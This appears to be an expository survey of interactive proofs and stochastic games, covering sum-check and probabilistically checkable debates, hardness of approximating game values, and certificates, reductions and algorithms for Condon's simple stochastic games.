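Straightening usually changes a polynomial's values at points other than 0 and 1, so each straightening needs its own round. Suppose Merlin has claimed that the straightened polynomial has value v at x = r. He sends the polynomial s from before straightening, and the referee checks that r × s(1) + (1 − r) × s(0) = v. Arthur then picks a new random value for x, and Merlin has to defend the value of s there. If v was wrong but the check passes, s must be wrong too, and it will probably differ from the correct polynomial at Arthur's new point. For a formula with n variables, this adds about n²/2 rounds, or about 5,000 when n is 100, but the messages stay short.

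The products can also make the final number as large as 2^(2^n). Merlin therefore names a large prime that doesn't divide it, and the players work modulo that prime. Choosing the prime doesn't help him cheat, because the number for a false formula is 0, which is still 0 modulo any prime.

This construction also shows that it is hard merely to estimate the value of a game against nature, which Papadimitriou's theorem had left open. Condon and colleagues use it to translate any PSPACE problem into SSAT. The resulting formula has value 1 if the answer is yes and a value below 2^(−n^ε) if the answer is no, where n is the number of variables and ε can be any constant less than 1. To build the formula, one can repeat the protocol until Merlin's chance of cheating successfully is tiny, and then write the referee's checks as clauses, with extra variables at the end in which the maximizer records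 the referee's working. Telling a value of 1 from a value of one in a thousand is therefore as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and so is estimating the value to within one per cent.

This reduction builds a new game in which nearly every random move is a good challenge, whereas the earlier one only replaced the competent opponent with coin flips.

### A judge who reads only a few bits

The referee in these games reads the whole exchange, which may run to thousands of rounds. Condon and colleagues proved that reading O(1) bits is enough, a constant number that doesn't grow with the length of the debate. In their debates, Merlin again argues for the claim and Arthur picks uniformly at random from his legal moves, which are all the strings of a certain length. The judge, or verifier, then flips O(log n) coins, at most a constant times log n, where n is the length of the input. The coins determine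 which bits of the transcript it reads, and it decides from those bits alone.

If the claim is true, Merlin must have a strategy that wins with certainty. If it is false, no strategy may win with probability above 1/3. Condon and colleagues showed that debates of this kind can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. They had already proved this for two competent debaters in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995). So even when the judge reads almost none of the debate, a debate with a random refuter can decide every problem that one with a competent refuter can.

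A verifier that runs Shamir's protocol but inspects only a few of its thousands of rounds will probably fail to catch a cheating Merlin. Each round starts from a single claim made in the round before, so Merlin needs to be inconsistent only once. For example, he can claim a sum of 7 and then continue as though he had said 6.

Condon and colleagues solve this with redundancy. They start from a chain of polynomials g₁, …, g_m. The original claim is about g₁, each claim about one polynomial reduces to two claims about the next, and the verifier can evaluate g_m directly.

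A technique that Lund and colleagues developed for a problem about matrices stops the claims from multiplying by merging them. Suppose Merlin has claimed values of g at two points and one of the values is false. If Arthur chose one claim at random to challenge, he might choose the true one. Instead, Merlin sends a one-variable polynomial that is supposed to give the values of g along the line through the two points. The referee checks it against both claims, and Arthur picks a random point on the line. If either claim is false, a polynomial that matches both must be wrong, and its value at Arthur's point is almost certainly wrong too. The same method merges a longer list of claims by running a curve through all the points.

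On every turn, Merlin must write out all his earlier claims about the polynomials again and add the new ones that follow from Arthur's latest challenge. He gets 2m turns after the first, although the chain has only m links. On his last turn, he also copies out all of Arthur's random strings.

The verifier reads Merlin's last turn and tests the claims about g_m by evaluating it. It also picks one of Merlin's other turns at random and checks that this turn follows correctly from the turn before and matches the last turn. It then compares one random bit of Arthur's actual string with Merlin's copy.

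Suppose the original claim is false. If more than half of Merlin's turns contain an inconsistency or a badly miscopied string, the verifier picks one of them at least half the time. It then notices the problem with probability at least 1/3, because a badly miscopied string has at least a third of its bits wrong. Each check therefore catches Merlin with probability at least 1/6, and after seven checks his chance of escape is below 30%. If at least m turns are in order, the falsehood moves one link down the chain at each of them and almost certainly reaches g_m, where the verifier finds it by direct calculation. Merlin can still miscopy a few bits to try to avoid a challenge that is bad for him, but the construction uses such a large range of numbers that this hardly helps.

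So far the verifier reads a few whole turns, which may be long. The last step reduces this to a few bits, using the methods behind the PCP theorem. That theorem states that any NP proof can be rewritten so that a verifier with O(log n) coins needs to read only a constant number of its bits. Merlin writes his turns in an error-correcting code, in which any two different messages differ in many places. At the end, for each possible outcome of the verifier's coin flips, he adds a proof that the verifier would have accepted. With O(log n) coins there are only polynomially many outcomes, so he can write all these proofs down. Arthur, who moves at random, doesn't have to encode anything.

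### Games whose values are hard to estimate

In SSAT, the maximizer can also aim to satisfy as many clauses as possible on average, instead of all of them. The interactive proofs alone don't show that this average is hard to estimate. If the formula describes a referee who reads everything, a cheating Merlin may violate just one clause out of thousands, so the average share of satisfied clauses is close to 1 whether or not the claim is true.

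Each outcome of the new verifier's coin flips gives a small group of clauses about the few bits the verifier would read. If the claim is true, the maximizer can satisfy every clause. If it is false, on average at least two thirds of the groups contain a violated clause. The groups have constant size, so a constant fraction of all clauses fails. Therefore, for some constant c below 1, estimating the average number of satisfied clauses to within a factor of c is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This constant must be above 7/8, because when each clause has three different variables, setting every variable by coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average.

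Condon and colleagues prove similar results for other games against nature. In the table, n is the size of the input and c is a positive constant that may differ between rows. If a polynomial-time method always came within the stated factor, P would equal PSPACE.

| Quantity under best play | Hard to estimate within a factor of |
|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying an SSAT formula | 2^(n^c) |
| Probability of crossing a network with failing links | 2^(n^c) |
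| Expected cost in Papadimitriou's dynamic Markov process | 2^(n^c) |
| Probability of winning the colouring game | 2^(n^c) |
| Probability of winning solitaire Mah-Jongg | n^c |
| Expected length of a game of Geography against a random player | n^c, for any c below ½ |

Most of these proofs start with a small difference in probability and amplify it. In a single copy of the network from the previous section, the traveller's chance of crossing is only somewhat lower when many clauses fail than when all are satisfied. Condon and colleagues join many copies, some in series, so that the traveller has to cross all of them, and some in parallel, so that crossing one is enough. The right arrangement pushes the higher probability towards 1 and the lower one towards 0.

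The construction for Geography is a chain of small graphs with a very long path at the end. The strategic player tries to make the game last as long as possible. If the formula is true, this player can always reach the path. If it is false, the player has a constant probability of getting stuck in each small graph, so the chance of reaching the path shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain.

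In the Mah-Jongg construction, satisfying more clauses lets the player uncover more of the hidden tiles. To win, the player has to find all w tiles in at least one of many sets. A player who uncovers a fraction q of the tiles finds all of any given set with probability about q^w, so a small difference in q becomes a large difference in the chance of winning.

Condon and colleagues had no such result for games like Hex, where a random opponent may place a piece anywhere on the board. Their constructions depend on knowing where the next random move will fall, as in Geography, where the player must move from the current position. They left open whether the value of Hex against a random player could be easy to compute, even exactly.

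Arnon, Chiesa and Yogev (2023), in *Hardness of Approximation for Stochastic Problems via Interactive Oracle Proofs*, study shorter games, in which a maximizer and a random player take k rounds to set the variables in a list of constraints. Each constraint involves a constant number of variables. When k is at most proportional to log n, estimating the average share of satisfied constraints to within a constant factor is as hard as any problem that a k-round Arthur–Merlin game can settle. For longer games, they prove hardness only for problems whose protocols can merge several claims into one, as sum-check does. Their method also gives a version of sum-check in which the verifier reads a constant number of bits.

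### What the guarantee depends on

These protocols protect against any false claim, however Merlin argues for it, but they accept a true claim only if he carries out the protocol correctly. An honest Merlin who claims a sum of 6 and then sends 2X + 3 by mistake loses at once, because 3 + 5 = 8. He would also lose if he gave a good argument in ordinary prose instead.

Merlin may need more computing power to follow the protocol than to find the answer. To prove that a formula is never true, he has to add up exponentially many terms. Arora and Barak describe as open the question of whether a weaker prover could prove the same thing with a different protocol.

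Arthur's challenges also have to be unpredictable. Suppose Merlin learns in advance that the first challenge will be 10. He can then send 87X + 61. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7 modulo 101, as his false claim requires, and its value at 10 is 22, the true value. From there he plays honestly and is certain to win. Partly random challenges are not enough either. If Arthur picks 0 half the time and Merlin knows it, the lies in the table above succeed with probability 7/8.

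Babai and Moran therefore require the verifier to toss the coins, which makes it hard to convince anyone else afterwards. Someone who reads the transcript later can't tell whether the challenges were random or Arthur and Merlin agreed on them beforehand. Babai and Moran suggest using a coin-tosser whom everyone trusts, or a committee with at least one trustworthy member. When Arthur moves only once, at the start, a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, could replace his move.

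Finally, the claim must be about a computation that the players can write out in full, because they need to turn every step into a polynomial. Lund and colleagues note that their theorem can fail if the computation may consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Fortnow and Sipser had already constructed an oracle for which some coNP problems have no interactive proof. A debate that depends on a witness's memory or an expert's taste contains such black-box steps, so Arthur has no polynomial on which to base his challenges.

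## Writing a game on a graph and certifying its value

The games in the last two sections have short rules but too many positions to list. When the positions can be listed, there is a simpler way to prove a game's value, without random challenges. Each player's best strategy takes up less space than the game itself, and anyone who has both strategies can compute the value in polynomial time.

Anne Condon defined simple stochastic games in *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992). The board is a directed graph, which is a set of vertices joined by arrows. A token starts on one vertex and moves along one arrow at a time. The maximizer picks the arrow at some vertices and the minimizer at others. The rest are chance vertices, where every outgoing arrow is equally likely. The maximizer wins if the token reaches the winning end point, and the minimizer wins if it reaches the losing end point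 or moves forever. The question is whether the maximizer wins with probability greater than ½ when both play as well as possible.

The definition in Srivathsan's lecture notes, *Simple Stochastic Games*, gives every vertex except the end points two outgoing arrows, so chance vertices are fair coins. Combining these coins produces other probabilities. For example, two tosses can send the token to v with probability ⅓ and to w with probability ⅔. One of the four outcomes leads to v, two lead to w, and the fourth leads back to the start for another two tosses. Bertrand and colleagues give a general construction in which the number of extra vertices grows only with the number of bits needed to write the probabilities.

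These games derive from the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Shapley's players move at the same time, each move brings a payment, and later payments count for less. Players who move simultaneously may have to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors, but Condon's players never need to randomize because they take turns and see everything.

Condon was studying computers with very little memory, proportional to log n for an input of length n. With 3 log n bits, for example, the memory has only n³ possible contents, so the number of configurations is polynomial and we can draw a vertex for each one. The machine's "there exists" steps become the maximizer's vertices, its "for all" steps become the minimizer's, and its coin tosses become chance vertices. The machine accepts if the value of the resulting game is above ½. Conversely, a machine with this much memory can play a simple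 stochastic game that it receives as input, because it only has to remember which vertex the token is on. Simple stochastic games therefore capture exactly the problems that such machines can decide.

### A game with four vertices

Here is a small game that starts at a:

- a (maximizer) leads to r or s.
- r (chance) leads to the winning end point or b.
- b (minimizer) leads to a or s.
- s (chance) leads to the winning or the losing end point.

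The token can go from a to r to b and back to a, so there is no last move from which to work backward. But we can still write down how the values depend on one another:

- s = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½
- b = min(a, s)
- r = ½ × 1 + ½ × b
- a = max(r, s)

The minimizer's better move at b is to s, which is worth ½. If returning to a were better, then b = a and r = ½ + a/2. Since a is at least r, a would have to be 1, but then moving to s would be better for the minimizer. So b = s = ½, which gives r = ¾ and a = max(¾, ½) = ¾. The maximizer wins with probability ¾, so the answer to Condon's question is yes.

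We can check this by trying every combination of fixed choices. The table gives the maximizer's chance of winning from a.

| | Minimizer goes from b to a | Minimizer goes from b to s |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer goes from a to r | 1 | ¾ |
| Maximizer goes from a to s | ½ | ½ |

If the maximizer always goes to r and the minimizer always returns to a, the token circles until the coin at r sends it to the winning end point, which happens with probability 1. Stalling is therefore a mistake for the minimizer, and stalling even some of the time gives the maximizer more than a ¾ chance of winning.

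### Short proofs of both answers

Condon proved that the question is in NP ∩ coNP, so both yes and no answers have short proofs. The main obstacle is that the value equations may have more than one solution when the graph has cycles. Suppose the minimizer can move from x to y or to the end point where the maximizer wins, and y leads only back to x. The equations are x = min(y, 1) and y = x, and setting x and y to the same number from 0 to 1 always satisfies them. The true value is 0, because the minimizer can keep the token moving between x and y forever.

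To avoid this, we turn the game into a stopping game, one that reaches an end point with probability 1 whatever the players do. Before each move, the game ends with probability ε, in which case the maximizer loses. If the graph has n vertices, ε = 8^−n is small enough, as we will see below. To produce this probability, we toss 3n fair coins before each move and end the game only if all of them come up tails. This adds on the order of n² vertices, so the new game is still of polynomial size.

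The new equations have exactly one solution. Take any two solutions, and let d be the largest difference between them at any vertex. Taking a maximum, a minimum or an average can't increase the largest difference, and the chance of ending multiplies it by 1 − ε. Both solutions satisfy the equations, so d is at most (1 − ε)d, and so d = 0. In the example above, the equations become x = (1 − ε) × min(y, 1) and y = (1 − ε) × x, and the only solution is x = y = 0.

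A function that always shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives a faster way to find the point that a contraction leaves unchanged, which made it possible to solve simple stochastic games in quasipolynomial time.

The solution also gives optimal strategies. Suppose the maximizer always moves to the successor with the larger number in the solution. The number at the token's current vertex then stays the same when the maximizer moves, stays the same on average at chance vertices, and either stays the same or rises when the minimizer moves. So its expected value never falls, however the minimizer plays. The game is certain to end, and the number is then 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The maximizer's chance of winning is therefore at least the number at the starting vertex.

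By the same reasoning, a minimizer who always moves to the smaller number keeps the maximizer's chance of winning from being any higher. The numbers are therefore the values of the game, and both players have optimal positional strategies. In a positional strategy, each move depends only on the token's current vertex, so neither player gains anything by remembering how the token got there.

This rule can fail in a game that may go on forever. Bertrand and colleagues give an example in which the maximizer can move either to the winning end point or to a vertex that leads straight back. Both successors have value 1, because the maximizer can always win later. But a maximizer who always breaks the tie by choosing the vertex that leads back never wins. The chance of ending rules this out, because delay then lowers the maximizer's chance of winning.

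Positional strategies are short. If each vertex has two outgoing arrows, a strategy needs only one bit for each of the player's vertices, so a strategy for a game with 1,000 vertices takes fewer than 1,000 bits. In stochastic satisfiability, by contrast, a strategy may need a separate reply to every sequence of coin flips.

The checker also has to calculate with the values, so they must not have too many digits. Once both players have fixed positional strategies, the token moves by chance alone and the values solve a system of linear equations. Bertrand and colleagues show that if the game has k chance vertices, all fair coins, the values are fractions with a common denominator of at most 2^k. The four-vertex game has two coins, and its values are fractions with denominator 4. The stopping version has many more coins, of order n², but its values still have polynomially many digits.

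This bound also explains why ε = 8^−n is small enough. A value above ½ whose denominator is at most 2^k must be at least ½ + 2^−(k+1), so we need the chance of ending to lower the value by less than 2^−(k+1).

When both strategies are fixed, the token eventually reaches an end point or enters a loop or region it can never leave. From any vertex, some route without repeated vertices leads to one of these outcomes. The route passes each coin at most once, so the token follows it with probability at least 2^−k and within n moves. The token therefore takes at most n × 2^k moves on average to reach one of these outcomes. The chance of ending early lowers the probability of a win by at most ε × n × 2^k, which is less than 2^−(k+1) for ε = 8^−n. So a value above ½ stays above ½, and a value of ½ or less can't rise.

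The chance of losing at each move must depend on the number of vertices as well as the number of coins. Bertrand and colleagues instead use 4^−k for a game with k coins, which is too large for some games. With one coin, the chance is ¼, so if the maximizer has a path of 100 forced moves to the winning end point, the value falls from 1 to almost 0.

The short proof is now a pair of positional strategies, one for each player. The checker solves the linear equations they produce and tests whether either player could do better at any vertex by taking the other arrow. If not, the computed numbers satisfy the value equations, and since these have only one solution, the numbers are the true values. The checker then compares the value at the start with ½. The same kind of proof works whether the answer is yes or no, so the problem is in both NP and coNP.

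The four-vertex game is already a stopping game, so we can check a claim about its value directly. Someone who claims a value of ¾ writes down "a to r, b to s". The linear equations give s = ½, b = ½, r = ¾ and a = ¾. Neither player gains by switching, since the maximizer would get only ½ by going to s and the minimizer would concede ¾ by returning to a, so the proof is correct. If they wrote "a to r, b to a" instead, the equations would give a = b = r = 1, and the test would fail at b because the minimizer could move to s and concede only ½.

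It is also possible to prove that the value is at least ½ without mentioning strategies or finding the exact values. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2025) replaces each value equation of a stopping game with an inequality. The number at a maximizer's vertex must be at most the larger of its successors' numbers, the number at a minimizer's vertex at most the smaller, and the number at a chance vertex at most the average. The end points keep the values 1 and 0. Numbers that satisfy these conditions never exceed the true values, so if the number at the start is at least ½, the game's value is too. In the four-vertex game, it is enough to assign ½ to each of a, r, b and s.

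### Why the problem is probably not NP-complete

A stronger result places the problem in UP ∩ coUP. UP is the class of problems for which every yes answer has exactly one acceptable proof, and coUP is the same for no answers. The list of values can serve as the proof because a stopping game has only one such list. The list is short because the denominators are bounded, and the checker can confirm it by substituting it into the value equations. A pair of optimal strategies can't serve as the proof, because there are several such pairs when two moves are equally good.

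If an NP-complete problem were in coNP, every problem in NP would have short proofs for its no answers. For example, given any social network and a group size, such as 300, there would be a short proof whenever the network contained no group of that size who were all friends. NP would then equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators Under (Absolutely) Halting*, see this as a strong reason to look for practical algorithms. But membership in UP ∩ coUP does not by itself provide a fast algorithm, and if each player has 50 two-way choices, there are 2^100 pairs of strategies.

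Chatterjee and colleagues also consider systems in which the weights at a chance vertex are non-negative but may add up to more than 1, as when one event sets off several others and we want the expected total. If the system eventually dies out, we can find an upper bound for every unknown in polynomial time. Dividing each unknown by its bound turns the system into an ordinary simple stochastic game of about the same size. Even when some weights are negative, the problem is still in UP ∩ coUP under suitable conditions on how the system dies out.

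### What makes the graph problem hard

The table compares the problem of deciding whether the value passes ½ for the two ways of describing a game.

| Who moves | Explicit graph | Formula-described game |
|---|---|---|
| Coins only | P, by linear equations | PP-complete |
| One strategist and coins | P, by linear programming | PSPACE-complete |
| Two strategists | P, by backward search | PSPACE-complete |
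| Two strategists and coins | NP ∩ coNP, quasipolynomial time | PSPACE-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for games on an explicit graph with all three kinds of vertex, but removing any one kind makes the problem easy.

If coin tosses decide every move, the values solve a system of linear equations. We first search the graph for vertices from which the token can't reach the winning end point and set their values to 0. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, recall the standard result that the equations for the remaining vertices then have exactly one solution.

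A game with a maximizer and coins but no minimizer is called a Markov decision process, and linear programming solves it. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities, and it can be solved in polynomial time. The equation a = max(r, s) is not linear, but it holds exactly when a is the smallest number that is at least r and at least s. We can therefore replace it with the inequalities a ≥ r and a ≥ s and minimize the sum of all the unknowns.

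In the four-vertex game, suppose we know that the minimizer always goes from b to s. The linear program is then to make a + r + b + s as small as possible, subject to

a ≥ r, a ≥ s, r = ½ + b/2, b = s and s = ½.

The answer is a = ¾, as before. If instead the minimizer has choices and the maximizer has none, we write b ≤ a and b ≤ s and maximize the total. In a game that may go on forever, we must also set the value to 0 wherever the minimizer can rule out a win, because otherwise a loop could get too high a value.

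This method fails when there are both players. The maximizer's unknowns should be as small as their inequalities allow and the minimizer's as large as theirs allow, but the unknowns depend on one another, so neither minimizing nor maximizing their sum gives the right answer in general.

Without coins, every value is 0 or 1, and a backward search finds them all. The search starts by marking the winning end point. It then repeatedly marks each of the maximizer's vertices that has an arrow to a marked vertex, and each of the minimizer's vertices whose arrows all lead to marked vertices, until there is nothing new to mark. The maximizer can force a win from any marked vertex. The minimizer can prevent a win from any unmarked vertex by always keeping the token on unmarked vertices. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

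A similar search answers some questions about games with coins. To find where the maximizer has any chance of winning, we treat each chance vertex as if the maximizer controlled it, since the coin could land in the maximizer's favor. To find where the maximizer wins with probability 1, we find the vertices where the maximizer has no chance, delete them along with every vertex from which the minimizer or an unlucky toss could move the token there, and repeat with what is left. Bertrand and colleagues show that both methods take polynomial time.

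So deciding whether the value is exactly 1 is easy on an explicit graph, though it is hard in stochastic satisfiability. On a graph, the hard part is comparing values strictly between 0 and 1.

### Other games that reduce to this one

Several other games on graphs, including some without coins, reduce to simple stochastic games. The players of these games care about what happens along the way rather than about reaching an end point.

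In a discounted game, each arrow carries a payment w from the minimizer to the maximizer. Each payment counts for λ times as much as an equal payment one move earlier, for some λ below 1. We can scale the payments to lie between 0 and 1, and the total so that receiving w on every move forever is worth w. An arrow with payment w to a vertex of value v is then worth λv + (1 − λ)w.

The same expression describes a chance vertex. With probability λ the token continues along the arrow, with probability (1 − λ)w the maximizer wins at once, and with probability (1 − λ)(1 − w) the maximizer loses at once. If λ is 0.9 and the payment w is 0.6, these probabilities are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. Discounting a payment thus has the same effect as a risk that the game will end before the payment arrives. Bertrand and colleagues replace every arrow with a chance vertex of this kind and obtain a stopping game with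 the same values.

In a mean-payoff game, the players care about the average payment per move in the long run. Zwick and Paterson, in *The Complexity of Mean Payoff Games*, reduce it first to a discounted game and then to a simple stochastic game. The discount factor λ has to be close enough to 1. Suppose the maximizer can choose between a loop that pays 1 on every move and a loop that alternates between 0 and 3, starting with 0. The second has the higher average, 1.5, but its discounted value is 3λ/(1 + λ), which is greater than the first loop's value of 1 only if λ is above ½. If λ were below ½, the maximizer would choose the wrong loop. Any game has finitely many pairs of positional strategies, and two different averages can't be arbitrarily close together. So for each game some λ below 1 leads to the right choice, and a program can compute such a λ in polynomial time.

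Even without coins, the goal of a game affects how hard it is to solve. A backward search solves the game of reaching an end point, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for mean-payoff games. The reduction from mean-payoff games to simple stochastic games adds coins.

A parity game gives each vertex a whole-number priority. Play never ends, and the maximizer wins if the lowest priority that recurs forever is even. Berthon and colleagues illustrate this with two firms competing for market share. A position has priority 0 if the firm Alpha holds well over half the market, 1 if it holds well under half, and 2 if it holds about half. Alpha wins if it keeps regaining its dominance, or if its share eventually stays near half. Parity games matter in software verification because solving one is equivalent to checking whether a system satisfies a specification in the modal μ-calculus, a widely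 used logic.

To turn a parity game into a mean-payoff game, we have the minimizer pay the maximizer at vertices with even priority, and the maximizer pay the minimizer at vertices with odd priority. In a game with n vertices, the payment at each priority is n times the payment at the next higher priority. A cycle that visits each vertex at most once then gives the maximizer a positive total exactly when its lowest priority is even, because one payment at that priority is larger than all the payments at higher priorities combined.

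The same chain of reductions, from parity to mean-payoff to discounted to simple stochastic games, also works when the original game has chance vertices. Berthon and colleagues reduce stochastic parity games to simple stochastic games in one step. In the new game, each time the token reaches a vertex, the game ends with a small probability, and the maximizer wins if the vertex's priority is even and loses if it is odd. Vertices with lower priorities are much more likely to end the game. If the token keeps alternating between priorities 1 and 2, and these end the game with probabilities of 1/100 and 1/10,000, the maximizer loses about 99% of the time, whereas in the original game the maximizer would certainly lose.

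These probabilities must also be so small that the game almost never ends before the token has settled into its long-run behaviour. Krishnendu Chatterjee and Nathanaël Fijalkow had designed the same kind of vertex for parity games without coins, where fixed strategies lead the token into a single cycle. With coins, the token may keep moving forever among a set of vertices and visit some very rarely, so Berthon and colleagues need smaller probabilities and a longer proof. They show that every optimal strategy in the new game is also optimal in the old one, and that the new game has polynomial size when its probabilities are written in binary. Any solver for simple stochastic games can therefore solve stochastic parity games, although Berthon and colleagues doubt that this would be efficient in practice because the probabilities are so small.

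The stochastic versions of parity, mean-payoff and discounted games are all equivalent to simple stochastic games, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for the rest. Soleymani and Farina point out that their quasipolynomial algorithm therefore applies to all of them. It also applies to parity and mean-payoff games without coins. A quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games without coins had existed since 2017, but its methods did not seem to extend to mean-payoff games.

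### From games to semidefinite programs

Bodirsky and colleagues connected these games to semidefinite programming. A semidefinite program generalizes a linear program. It can also require a matrix that depends on the unknowns to be positive semidefinite. For a symmetric two-by-two matrix with x and z on the diagonal and y in the other two places, this means that x and z are nonnegative and y² ≤ xz. Linear programs can't express the second condition.

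Their reduction starts from the inequalities that certify a value of at least ½. The idea is to choose a very large number B and replace each unknown v with V = B^v:

- The minimizer's condition, that v is at most each of two numbers u and w, becomes V ≤ U and V ≤ W.
- The chance condition, that v is at most (u + w)/2, becomes V² ≤ UW.
- The maximizer's condition, that v is at most the larger of u and w, becomes approximately V ≤ U + W.

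The last of these is only approximate, but the error shrinks as B grows, because the larger of U and W dominates the sum. If u is ¾, w is ½ and B is a million, U is about 31,600 and W is 1,000. Their sum corresponds to a v of about 0.752, compared with the exact limit of 0.75. All three conditions now fit into a semidefinite program.

A game's values can differ by as little as about 2^−k, and B may need exponentially many digits to tell them apart, which would take too long to write out. However, semidefinite programs can describe very large numbers briefly. If each unknown must be at least the square of the one before, starting from 2, then after k steps the last is at least 2^(2^k). This gives only a lower bound, so Bodirsky and colleagues define the numbers they need exactly by using duality, which pairs each semidefinite program with a second one that bounds its optimum. The whole translation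 takes polynomial time. The revised version, *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility*, extends it to conditions that may also add a constant to an unknown, as the payments in a mean-payoff game do.

A polynomial-time test of whether a semidefinite program has a solution would therefore solve all of these games. No such test is known, and deciding whether a solution exists may be harder than solving the games, since it is not even known to be in NP. One reason is the large numbers that make the reduction possible. The smallest solution of a semidefinite program may have exponentially many digits, so writing it down is not always a short proof, whereas the list of values for a simple stochastic game is always short enough to serve as one.

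## Computing the value: which algorithm to use and where each one fails

Checking that a pair of strategies is optimal is quick, but finding such a pair can be slow. The usual methods, value iteration and strategy improvement, are short programs that do well on most games but take exponential time on a few. Researchers found methods with better guarantees in 1995 and in October 2026. In November 2026, Kalai (2026) listed a polynomial-time algorithm in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

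### Value iteration

Value iteration starts by assigning 1 to the winning end point and 0 to every other vertex. In each round, it recomputes every number by substituting the previous round's numbers into the value equations. After t rounds, the number at a vertex is the maximizer's best chance of winning within t moves. On the four-vertex game with value ¾, five rounds give the exact answer.

If every move ends the game with probability at least 1/10, the error shrinks by at least a tenth per round, and 132 rounds bring it below one in a million. More generally, if each round shrinks the error by at least a fraction γ, reaching an error of ε takes at most on the order of (1/γ) × log(1/ε) rounds (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026, *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*). In the stopping games of the previous section, γ was 8^−n, so the bound is exponential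 in n.

Some games do take that long. One example is a chain of n coins, with no choices for either player. Heads moves the token to the next coin, tails sends it back to the first, and the maximizer wins after n heads in a row. The maximizer is certain to win eventually, so the value is 1. But a run of n heads takes 2^(n+1) − 2 tosses on average, and after t rounds, value iteration has counted only the wins that happen within t moves. With 20 coins, it needs about 1.5 million rounds to raise its estimate at the first coin above ½.

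Programs often stop when no number changes by more than, say, one in a million in a round. On the 20-coin chain, such a program stops after 20 rounds and returns a value of about one in a million, although the maximizer always wins the game.

A second run can catch this error. It starts with 1 everywhere except at the losing end point, so its numbers are upper bounds on the true values, while the first run's are lower bounds. On the coin chain, the second run stays at 1 while the first is still near 0, which shows that the first answer can't be trusted. In a stopping game, the two runs converge to the same values. In other games, the second run can stay too high forever, for example around a loop in which the minimizer can keep the token.

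### Strategy improvement

Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp described a different method in 1966. For a stopping game, it goes like this:

1. Choose any positional strategy for the maximizer.
2. Find the minimizer's best reply and the resulting values with a linear program.
3. At each of the maximizer's vertices, switch to the other arrow if it leads to a higher value.
4. If there was nothing to switch, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

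In the four-vertex game, suppose the maximizer starts by going from a to s. Then a is worth ½ and r is worth ¾, so the maximizer switches to r. The minimizer's best reply is now to go from b to s, which makes a worth ¾, and no further switch helps.

Each switch raises the value of at least one vertex and lowers none, so no strategy repeats and the loop must end. Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*, notes that making several improving switches at once also improves the strategy, though sometimes by less than any of them would alone.

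A maximizer with n two-way choices has 2^n strategies, but can always reach the best one in at most n improving switches. Suppose we delete every arrow except the current and the optimal one at each vertex. The optimal strategy is still optimal in this smaller game. If the current strategy is worse, some switch improves it, and every remaining switch is to an optimal arrow. Repeating this reaches the optimal values after at most one switch per vertex. The hard part is choosing those switches without already knowing the optimal strategy.

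The most natural rule for strategy improvement is to make the best improving switch at every vertex at once. In 2009 Oliver Friedmann built parity games on which this takes exponentially many rounds, because the successive strategies simulate a binary counter. John Fearnley then adapted the construction to games with one player and chance. So this rule can take exponential time even on games that a single linear program solves in polynomial time.

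These are carefully designed games, and Zwick writes that the method seems to work very well in practice. Smoothed analysis, which measures an algorithm's average running time after small random changes to the numbers in a game, may help explain why. According to Soleymani and Farina, Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra proved in 2024 that strategy improvement takes polynomial time in this sense on a class of discounted and mean-payoff games without coins. Later papers gave smoothed polynomial-time algorithms for such games on every graph. Strategy improvement also takes polynomial time on any game with a fixed discount factor.

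### Shortcuts and a quadratic program

Letting both players switch strategies at once, to save time, can make the process cycle forever. Each player improves against a strategy that the other is just giving up, so the values no longer rise steadily. In a 1993 survey, *On Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games*, Condon showed that this and three other natural approaches are wrong.

As the previous section explained, a single linear program doesn't work for both players either. For the four-vertex game, its constraints would be

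a ≥ r, a ≥ s, b ≤ a, b ≤ s, r = ½ + b/2 and s = ½.

Minimizing the total gives a = ½ and b = 0, and maximizing it gives a = 1, but the true values are a = ¾ and b = ½.

Condon's survey offers a quadratic program as a remedy. It keeps these constraints but minimizes a different quantity. For each vertex where a player moves, we multiply its distance from one successor by its distance from the other, and we add up the products. In the example, this gives

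(a − r)(a − s) + (a − b)(s − b).

Under the constraints, neither product can be negative. A product is 0 exactly when the vertex has the same number as one of its successors, so in a stopping game the total is 0 only at the true values. The guess a = 1, b = 0 gives a total of ¼ + ½ = ¾, while a = ¾, b = ½ gives 0.

Condon also proved that a local minimum, a point that no small change improves, is enough. But the quantity is not convex in general, since it contains products of different unknowns. There is no general polynomial-time method for finding local minima of such programs. A standard solver may still do well on a small game, and anyone can check its answer by seeing whether the total is 0.

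### Games with few coins

A backward search solves a game with no chance vertices, so a game with only a few should not be much harder. In 2008 Hugo Gimbert and Florian Horn turned this idea into an algorithm that guesses the order of the chance vertices by value.

Once we have guessed an order of the chance vertices, the maximizer tries to steer the token to the highest-ranked one possible and the minimizer to the lowest. Nothing is random between coin tosses, so backward searches find the best moves. These moves fix both strategies, and linear equations then give the values. If the values agree with the guessed order, and the maximizer isn't passing up a way to make progress, the strategies are optimal.

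The four-vertex game has two chance vertices, r and s. If we guess that s is worth more than r, the maximizer moves from a to s, and the token reaches s from b whichever way the minimizer moves. Then b = s = ½ and r = ½ + ¼ = ¾, so r is worth more than s and the guess was wrong. If we guess that r is worth more, the maximizer moves from a to r and the minimizer from b to s. Then r = ¾ and s = ½, which is consistent with the guess.

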